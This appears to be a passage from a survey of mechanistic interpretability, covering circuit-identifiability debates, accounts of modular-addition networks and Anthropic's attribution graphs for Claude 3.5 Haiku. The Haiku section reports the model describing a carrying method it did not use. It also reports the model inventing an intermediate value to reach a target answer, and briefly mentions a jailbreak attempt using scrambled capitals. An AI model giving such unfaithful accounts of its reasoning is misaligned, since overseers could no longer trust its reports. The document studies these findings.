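The last patch works because patching along the diagonal splits the first unit's difference of 4 between the two runs equally across the first two units. This sets the second unit to 2, a value it never has in normal operation. The output changes from 1 to 5, as if the experimenter had found where the network stores x, although the third unit still contains 1.

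Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2. In each of two places between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, they trained a direction so that patching it would change which name position the model avoids. One place was the residual stream, which, according to Wang and colleagues, carries the signal. The other was an MLP block that plays no significant part in the circuit. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. At 100% the model's average preference for the correct name is gone, and above that it is reversed.

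| Place | Trained direction | The direction without its disconnected part | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that has no effect on later computation. In the MLP block, 3,072 activations feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the outputs. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect of the patch in the MLP block but hardly changed the effect of the patch in the residual stream. Patching the whole MLP block even made the model slightly more confident in the correct name.

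Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They show that by the same test, the direction of the third unit in the toy network, which everyone accepts, would also be illusory. Only part of this direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), affects the output, and patching along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They think the network can be described as copying x in two ways, much as x − x + x equals x. They also point out that the patch in the MLP block changed the model's preferred name only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything.

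Their criticism of the test is correct, and Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction between the directions is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden units exchanges the directions' roles. But other evidence against the MLP direction does not depend on the test. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction in it, with an even stronger effect, so finding one is not evidence of anything the block has learned. The low rate of changed predictions is not decisive, because several parts contribute to the signal and a single part that shifts nearly half of the logit difference would be important.

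Entity realists regard successful manipulation as good evidence that a thing exists. These experiments show that a manipulation can partly create the pathway through which it works, especially if researchers train the manipulation to produce the desired output. But the results for the residual stream support the original circuit. The S-inhibition heads write to the direction that Makelov and colleagues found there. This direction is close to the one to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

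### Listing every circuit in a tiny network

Nobody can try every subset of GPT-2's parts, so none of these tests shows how many other circuits would have passed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

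Méloux and colleagues wanted to know whether the field's criteria make an explanation *identifiable*, meaning that only one explanation satisfies them. An explanation here consists of an algorithm and its location in the network. Two explanations are incompatible if they address the same behaviour in the same way but give different algorithms or locations. The team tested two strategies.

| | Location first | Algorithm first |
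|---|---|---|
| Search | List the sub-networks, then find logic gates that fit their neurons | Choose an algorithm, then find neurons that hold its intermediate values |
| Criterion | The sub-network gets every answer right by itself, and each neuron's activations agree with its gate | Swapping intermediate values between inputs always has the effect that the algorithm predicts |
| What passed | 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each | 159 placements of two algorithms |

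That makes 45,702 explanations of a network that has four possible inputs. The two algorithms take different steps. One checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, then combines the results. The other checks whether the first input is on without the second and whether the second is on without the first, then outputs 1 if either is true.

One reason so many explanations pass is that activations are continuous but logic gates are binary, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff. If a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are, a cutoff of 0.5 makes it an OR gate and a cutoff of 1.5 makes it an AND gate.

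Another is that some combinations of values never occur. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues list in full, an interpretation of the last hidden layer gives its two neurons opposite values on every input, so four different gates fit the output neuron.

| Proposed output gate | Only first on | Only second on | Both on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second is on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First is off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
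| Second is on and first is off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second is on or first is off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first two columns ever occur, and the gates give the same output in both. This is a small example of underdetermination, and more ordinary inputs would not tell the gates apart.

Redundancy in a network further increases the number of explanations that pass. A sub-network passes if it can do the task after everything else is removed, even if the full network does not depend on it. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism, each copy passes, and so do many combinations of them.

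However, the counts overstate how much the explanations differ. In a second example, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR and found that four fitted the network. Two of these, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", used the same neurons and differed only in which values counted as on. The other two added a redundant step. Most people would say the four are versions of one algorithm. But the main example contains two clearly different algorithms, and the criteria gave no way to choose between them.

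### Can better evidence pick out one explanation?

Preferring the simplest explanation may not solve this problem. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

Stricter tests are more promising. The four gates in the table imply different results when an experimenter forces both neurons on or both off, so two interventions would distinguish them. But these states never occur naturally, and the network's behavior in them may have little to do with its normal operation. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring researchers to account for every part that they leave out. Wang and colleagues' completeness test already does something similar. In a network with two copies of a mechanism, either copy alone would fail this test, but the two together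 would pass, which removes one source of false rivals. However, the best-studied circuit in a language model fails the test when researchers search for the worst case, so a strict standard might leave them with no accepted explanation rather than a single one.

Evidence from the weights can help because it does not come from the same swaps and removals. The name movers' weights copy almost any name, and a rival account of those heads would have to explain why. Wang and colleagues did not have time for comparable checks on the duplicate token and induction heads, so the first step of their algorithm has weaker support than the last. Weights are not enough on their own, though, since Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in their networks and could still interpret the networks in thousands of ways.

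Changes to training had mixed effects. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, up to about four gates. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Noise in the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Untrained networks that computed a gate by chance also had several explanations, so the ambiguity does not come from training.

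The remaining option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experiments. They think the dispute between Makelov and Wu arises from different goals, because a direction that predicts and controls the output is useful whatever its normal role. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to steer a model, but not enough for someone who wants to monitor or remove a mechanism, because a monitor in the wrong place would miss what the model is doing. Unlike the two versions of mechanics, explanations that disagree about untried interventions make different predictions, so a further experiment could show that one of them is wrong.

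### From logic gates to language models

It is unclear how far these results apply to large networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the location-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the other. The number fell when networks learned more tasks. A language model is far wider than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so the two trends would have opposing effects, and extrapolating either would be a mistake.

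Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. The ambiguity therefore persists with realistic data, but those last layers had only three neurons each, so this is still mostly a result about small networks. They accept that the problem may not affect large language models, but argue that anyone who thinks it doesn't should explain why.

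*Case Study*, an online assessment of the name-completion circuit, states that Méloux and colleagues found equally faithful rivals to it in GPT-2, but their paper contains no such experiment. GPT-2 does have at least two similarly faithful circuits for the task, but the simpler one, which Wang and colleagues used for comparison, is a subset of the full one and follows the same algorithm. The assessment makes a better point about specificity. Wang and colleagues did not test whether removing the circuit's 26 heads also harms other abilities, so some of the heads may do a more general job than completing names.

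The circuit is also now too well known for some kinds of replication to be informative. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer from GPT-5 that describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and wrongly attributes the published work on the circuit to Anthropic. An AI agent that reports finding the circuit may therefore only be repeating its training data. A more informative replication would retrain GPT-2 from different random weights or study another model, where nobody has published the answer. Wang and colleagues did a preliminary study of GPT-2 medium, the next larger version. They again found a small set of heads that affected the output directly, but not all of these heads attended to the two names, so the larger model seems to do something more complicated.

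## Modular addition: successive accounts of one learned algorithm

Modular addition works like a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1 because the count starts again after 12. More generally, (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Small networks trained to compute such sums are the best-understood case in interpretability, because researchers can run them on every possible input and mathematicians understand the task completely. Even so, since 2023 researchers have revised their account of how these networks compute the sums several times.

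### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add numbers mod 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

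Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds by rotating points around circles:

1. The embedding places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs to get the cosine and sine for a + b. They use identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y.
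3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which equals 1 if c is right, and add the results for all the frequencies.

For example, let p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
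| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the closest wrong answers score 0.62 and the correct answer scores 1, so a moderate amount of noise could change the answer. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, and when the network adds the scores from all three frequencies, every wrong answer falls to −0.5. The network needs multiple frequencies even more when p = 113, because a single frequency would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998.

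Of the 56 possible frequencies, six stood out in the network's embeddings, and later layers used five of them. The weights from the neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines of those five. When Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' activations along the matching directions, the cosines and sines for a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance.

They then removed frequencies from the output scores. Removing any of the five seriously hurt performance, but removing any other frequency did not. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise.

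They also used the five frequencies to track the mechanism during training. *Restricted loss* measures how well the network does with only these frequencies, and *excluded loss* measures how well it does on the training data without them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the test loss stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was already starting to rely on rotation for pairs it had memorised. Test performance jumped only later, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised solution.

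According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely for grokking. They also report that a later explanation, based on competition between memorising and generalising circuits, correctly predicted a new effect called ungrokking, in which a network loses its ability to generalise. Realists value this kind of success most, though it supports the idea of two competing circuits more than the trigonometric details. The measures have a practical limit, since researchers had to understand the finished network before they could define them, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

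The second step was the least secure part of the account. The outputs of most neurons were close to products of sines and cosines, but a ReLU neuron does not multiply its inputs, and the paper did not explain how the products arise. Most of the later revisions concern this step.

### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this algorithm the *clock* and found that some networks seem not to use the multiplication. The researchers compared two transformers that added numbers mod 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply because its weights depend on the input, and the other had constant attention weights.

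In the *pizza* algorithm, which they attributed to the second network, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on a single line through the centre. The network therefore only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. That requires absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can supply, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score at each frequency becomes

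|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. If the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices meet and the network can hardly tell one slice from another. Different sums are therefore hard for the two algorithms, even when the answer is the same.

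| Score of the right answer, 2, when p = 7 | 1 + 1 | 3 + 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock, k = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza, k = 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Clock, k = 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pizza, k = 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 1.75 |

Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle in the embeddings of the constant-attention network. The network then got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b in this way.

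The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores for a single circle, but the clock formula explained 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds a similar overlap in artificial data, where each algorithm's formulas explain 81% of the variance in scores generated by the other. So a high share of explained variance, which was part of the original paper's evidence, cannot by itself show which algorithm a network uses.

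When Zhong and colleagues varied the amount of attention gradually, they found a sharp transition between the two algorithms. They also found networks that fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had clean circles in their embeddings, as did about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Their test for circles was strict, because a network could fail it if its main directions each mixed two frequencies. But some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later work.

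This revision kept the circles, the frequencies and the cosine of a + b − c. It replaced the multiplication for some networks and dropped the assumption that all networks trained on the same sums would learn the same algorithm.

### From sums to shuffles

Modular addition is the simplest of many *group operations*, which combine two elements to give a third and obey a few algebraic rules. Another is following one shuffle of five cards with a second. There are 120 possible shuffles, and any two in a row have the same effect as a single shuffle.

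In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed one algorithm for all such operations. A *representation* assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer c. It scores each c by the trace of the final matrix (the sum of the numbers on its diagonal), because the correct c gives the identity matrix, whose trace is as large as possible.

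For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This is twice the earlier formula, so the Fourier account is a special case. Each frequency corresponds to an *irreducible* representation, meaning one that does not split into smaller ones. In a network trained on the five-card shuffles, two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. The representations a network learned varied between training runs.

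In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same architecture on the same task and concluded that the network does not multiply these matrices. They think it runs many simple checks, such as whether the combined shuffle moves the top card to the bottom.

Suppose the first shuffle moves the top card to position m, and the second moves the card in position n to the bottom. The combined shuffle moves the top card to the bottom only if m = n. The network can check this by giving the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracting the value for m from the value for n, which gives zero only if they match. All the shuffles that move the top card to a given position form a *coset*, and a neuron of this kind treats every shuffle in a coset alike. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final positions, are enough to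 identify any shuffle.

This account predicts that replacing ReLU with the absolute value in a trained network should improve it. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative differences as well as for a match, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to tell them apart. The absolute value should remove this ambiguity. Stander and colleagues made the replacement in 128 networks. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, a result that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

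They found most of the earlier evidence compatible with both accounts. For instance, a network that counts how many cosets two shuffles share also produces scores that correlate with the trace. But they could not find the matrix products in the neurons. They kept the observation that the weights concentrate on a few representations, but explained it as a side effect of the cosets and replaced the earlier algorithm.

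Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The representation matrices permute a small set of vectors, much as turning or reflecting a tetrahedron exchanges its corners. For the five-card shuffles, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The weights for a shuffle depend only on where it sends one of these vectors, so they can take at most five values and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Because the vectors belong to a single representation, the weights also show the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Both sets of observations still hold, but neither earlier algorithm is a complete explanation. Wu and colleagues call their account a step towards unification.

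### Turning an explanation into a proof

To test whether their account was better, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which developed it on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Running a network on every possible input proves what share it gets right. This requires no understanding of the network, but it is slow, and impossible for most real networks. A good explanation of how the network works should make a shorter proof possible.

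To construct the proof, a program first builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates by how much the right answer outscores its rivals in it. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones, and counts an input as proven only if the right answer's lead is too large for those differences to overturn. Because the program checks everything against the real weights, a false explanation would lead to a weak guarantee rather than a false one.

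For example, with sums mod 7, suppose the explanation is, correctly, that the network's scores are roughly the sums of the three cosines. The ideal scores, which are exactly those sums, depend only on a + b − c, so checking seven cases covers all 49 pairs of inputs. The right answer always leads by 3.5. If the program can show that no real score differs from its ideal value by more than 1, the lead is at least 1.5, and the program has proved that the network gets every sum right.

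If the explanation includes only k = 1, the ideal lead is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, but the real score for the right answer is about 2 higher than the ideal one because the explanation omits two cosines. The possible departures are larger than the lead, so the program cannot prove that the network gets even one sum right, although the network is as accurate as before.

For the five-card shuffles, Wu and colleagues produced proofs three times faster than running every input. They could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, but could not obtain any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that their account captures something in the weights that the others left out.

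Compact proofs avoid some of the problems with the faithfulness scores for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2. Their guarantee covers every input instead of an average, and it does not depend on whether one inserts zeros or means. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also values the method because it rewards explanations that are both accurate and simple.

A weak guarantee is harder to interpret than a strong one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* found that small, unstructured errors add up quickly, because a proof has to assume the worst case for each. An essentially correct explanation could therefore prove very little about a noisy network, which may have happened with some of the other 55%. Because the proof concerns accuracy, it also couldn't distinguish between two explanations that led to equally good bounds.

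The approach has also helped with the gap in the 2023 account of modular addition. Wu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yip and others, who bounded the network's errors by treating its ReLU neurons as a form of numerical integration, in which many neurons together approximate a smooth function that none computes alone.

### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and ordinary MLPs all carry out the same abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets share only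 one number.

A prime such as 7 or 113 has no smaller factors, so the exact method does not work, but a network can approximate it. In the table for 3 + 6, the scores are positive at 1, 2 and 3 for k = 1, at 2, 5 and 6 for k = 2, and at 0, 2 and 4 for k = 3. Only 2 is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets *approximate cosets* and see them as a link between modular addition and the coset circuits for shuffles.

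McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network picks frequencies at random, a number that grows with the logarithm of p is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew in this way across a wide range of p. With sums mod 66, where exact cosets exist, networks favoured the frequencies that produce them. These findings do more than redescribe earlier observations. But they could not explain why MLPs with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings learn every frequency, while those with an extra layer or a trained embedding learn only a handful.

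Their account keeps the frequencies and the sum of cosines. It replaces the description of the first-layer neurons, whose inputs fit a sum of a wave in a and a wave in b better than a product of the two. It also drops the idea that clocks and pizzas are fundamentally different, though partly by describing both more abstractly. They compare this to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but someone who wants to know whether 3 + 6 is harder for a network than 1 + 1 still needs to know the implementation.

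Largely the same team claims in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the implementations are nearly the same too. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined the inputs to the neurons of one frequency. In both networks, the points representing these inputs filled a disc, as averaging predicts, whereas the clock algorithm would put them on a circle. They found similar patterns across hundreds of other networks and concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

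That conclusion may depend on which part of the network is measured. *Grokking Can Be Steered* studied the outputs of networks that add mod 31, using a measure from Zhong and colleagues that is close to 1 if the score of the right answer does not depend on a − b. Its value was 0.85 for Zhong and colleagues' clock and 0.17 for their pizza, but at least 0.976 for all of these networks, so by this measure their outputs are more clock-like than the original clock's. The two results are compatible because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found their discs earlier, in the inputs to the neurons. They also describe an architecture that keeps a and b separate at that stage and whose outputs hardly depend on a − b. A network can therefore produce clock-like outputs without having a clock's circle in the inputs to its neurons.

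### Is this the continuity that structural realists need?

Structural realists expect a theory's equations to survive even when the entities they were thought to describe are abandoned, as Fresnel's equations survived in Maxwell's theory. The expression cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) has survived in this way. The pizza algorithm multiplies it by another factor, representation theory includes it as a trace, and McCracken and colleagues sum it over random frequencies. The removal experiments had also identified the frequencies as what the network's performance depended on before anyone revised the account. Selective realists have trouble showing that the essential parts of past physical theories were identified before those theories were revised.

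The newest work provides a still closer parallel. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that the input weights in ReLU MLPs are close to square waves, which jump between two values, rather than smooth sine waves. But the phases (the positions of the peaks) are still related as rotation requires, with the output phase equal to the sum of the two input phases.

In the same paper, the researchers built idealised networks using the phases of networks that had failed to generalise. The idealised networks reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the originals. They concluded that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there. The phases clearly contain useful information, but the researchers supplied the form of the algorithm, so some of the accuracy may come from their construction, as a powerful probe's accuracy can come partly from the probe itself.

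Earlier researchers had studied modular multiplication and found a mixture of all frequencies with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the clock account to this task by relabelling each number with its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. With base 3 and modulus 7, 3 is 3¹ and 6 is 3³, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁴, which is 4. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, whether researchers saw a simple structure depended on the labels they chose.

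However, some of the continuity comes from the mathematics of the task. We can write any function of a number mod p as a sum of sines and cosines, so finding frequencies in a network is a discovery only if a few of them are enough. The task also stays the same if we shift all the numbers around the circle, and sines and cosines are the natural way to describe anything with that symmetry. Accounts of very different mechanisms could therefore share the same equation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises a related objection to theories of how these networks learn, which assume from the start that the Fourier basis is relevant. It tries to derive the frequencies from the training data instead. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) found sinusoidal weights with an unusual training procedure, which helps the case for the frequencies by showing that such weights are not peculiar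 to ordinary gradient descent.

So the successive accounts agree enough to support a limited claim, that many of these networks contain a few frequencies and use them to get the answer, but they differ on the algorithm. For the shuffles, every revised account kept the representations, but researchers went from regarding them as the mechanism to regarding them as a consequence of it. Structural realists can accept that outcome more easily than interpretability researchers, who set out to find the steps between input and output.

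### Does success on a toy task count?

One objection is that researchers chose tasks on which they were likely to succeed. Mathematicians worked out the theory of modular addition long ago, and Fourier analysis is a standard tool for studying it, so someone who finds sine waves in the weights knows what they are for. Nobody has a comparable theory of how to recognise a harmful request or write a good summary. Stander and colleagues say they had the advantages of a small network, a well-studied task and access to every possible input, and they expect real models to be harder. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their progress measures apply only to this kind of task.

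The objection is right about the successes, which are weak evidence of how often the same methods would work on a language model. The failures are more informative. Two teams with all these advantages studied the same kind of one-layer network and described different algorithms, and a third found both descriptions incomplete. Researchers would probably not agree more easily about a model with billions of parameters and no known solution to compare it with.

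There is some evidence that large models also contain compact mechanisms for arithmetic. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and others on Llama-3.1-8B, which uses the same addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This supports the hope that large models contain general algorithms that researchers can find. But the small networks would have led us to expect a circle with 12 positions for the months, whereas Llama uses a base-10 mechanism and has no separate one for the 12-month cycle.

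## Attribution graphs: tracing computation through a substitute model

The networks that learned to add mod 113 had 512 neurons and performed a single task. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, is far too large and does too many different things to be analyzed in the same way. Anthropic's researchers therefore replaced part of it with components that are easier to interpret, traced the computation in this substitute, and checked their findings in the original model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Haiku.

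### Building the substitute

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computed them. A *transcoder* predicts an MLP block's output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. It can therefore take the block's place. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

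Anthropic uses a *cross-layer* version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of the MLP block at that layer and every later one. If a model strengthens the same signal over several layers, one feature can represent all of those steps. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 are active on an average token.

The researchers replace all the MLP blocks with the transcoder to get a *replacement model*. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so they make a corrected version for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each imitated output and the real one, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention weights at their values from the original run.

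With these values fixed, one feature's influence on another is its activation multiplied by a constant weight, and the influences on a feature add up. For example, if features with activations of 2 and 3 feed into a third through weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and an error term adds 0.3, the third feature's total input is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. The feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold.

An *attribution graph* shows the active features as points and their influences as arrows, leading from the words of the prompt to the model's next token. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the points that contribute least. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

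### Two paths to 95

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph contains separate paths for the rough size of the answer and for its last digit. In the first path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

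The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such a step. If a feature receives one contribution from each number, its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active for both of the first two sums must therefore be active for at least one of the other two, so no single feature can detect exactly the sums equal to 5 directly from the two numbers.

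The researchers could also check their labels for arithmetic features by recording how each feature responds to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. From ordinary text alone, they had wrongly concluded that the feature for 6 and 9 detects any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be more common for features that concern, say, refusing a request, because nobody can list all the cases.

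They then intervened in Haiku itself. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer to 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9, but did not change the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The results are good evidence that the model computes the last digit and the rough size on separate paths, but the graph does not predict exactly what happens when one path is disrupted.

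The most convincing test used a text that contains no written sum. The same feature for adding 6 and 9 is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to supply the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected from labels based on sums.

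### What the model reports about its own arithmetic

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced how it produced 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before, and nothing in the paths they describe corresponds to carrying a 1.

They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but it learned to add without reference to any explanation. The graph is incomplete, so it cannot rule out carrying somewhere in Haiku. But a model that imitates textbooks would probably describe the textbook method whatever it did internally, so its reply is only weak evidence that it carries.

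Written reasoning can mislead more seriously. In another of their cases, the model worked backwards from a target answer, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it. Someone who read only the text would have thought the calculation produced the answer.

Haiku has something like knowledge of what it knows. Features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Changing these features could make the model behave as if it knew things it did not. But the mechanism may respond to little more than familiarity. In one case, the model attributed an invented paper to a researcher, apparently because it recognised the researcher's name.

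### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also asked whether Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features influenced the last word and also the word "like", which sets up the comparison. The researchers had expected the model, which produces one word at a time, to begin the second line without a planned rhyme and look for one only when it reached the end.

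When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". They also tried suppressing the features for both candidate words and adding features for "green", one position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the added word 70% of the time. One altered line ended in "a timid hare", so the features seem to represent the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

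Ameisen and colleagues often had to add features at well above their usual strength, so, as with the Golden Gate latent, adding features is weaker evidence of what the model normally does than suppressing them. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack the relevant features, or the model may not always plan. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs", and the poem is good evidence that the model sometimes plans.

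### How much the graphs leave out

The uncorrected replacement model for a smaller, 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong. It also excluded easy tokens, which the original predicted with at least 80% confidence, and this probably lowered the score. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, so the substitute is less accurate for Haiku, the model used in the best-known examples.

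Error terms supply whatever the transcoder misses, but nobody can interpret them, and the graph does not show what caused them. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and 39% from error terms. For some prompts, error terms hide nearly all of the computation. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals, Haiku refused, but the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal because almost all the points on the scrambled words were error terms.

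Freezing attention leaves a different kind of gap. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it omits the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word rather than another. Earlier work on induction heads had explained this.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, and they published cases from the successful quarter. They warn that even these explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

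### The right outputs by a different route

A transcoder could reproduce an MLP block's outputs without computing them as the block does, just as two programs can sort the same list using different steps. The error terms don't help with this problem, because they would make the corrected model's output match the original's exactly on the chosen prompt even if the transcoder always output zero.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates the problem in a network that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. Two ReLU neurons per number are enough, as in the pizza algorithm, and a transcoder trained on random lists finds this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same list, three 1s followed by zeros. The transcoder learned a feature specific to that list, although the network processes it like any other.

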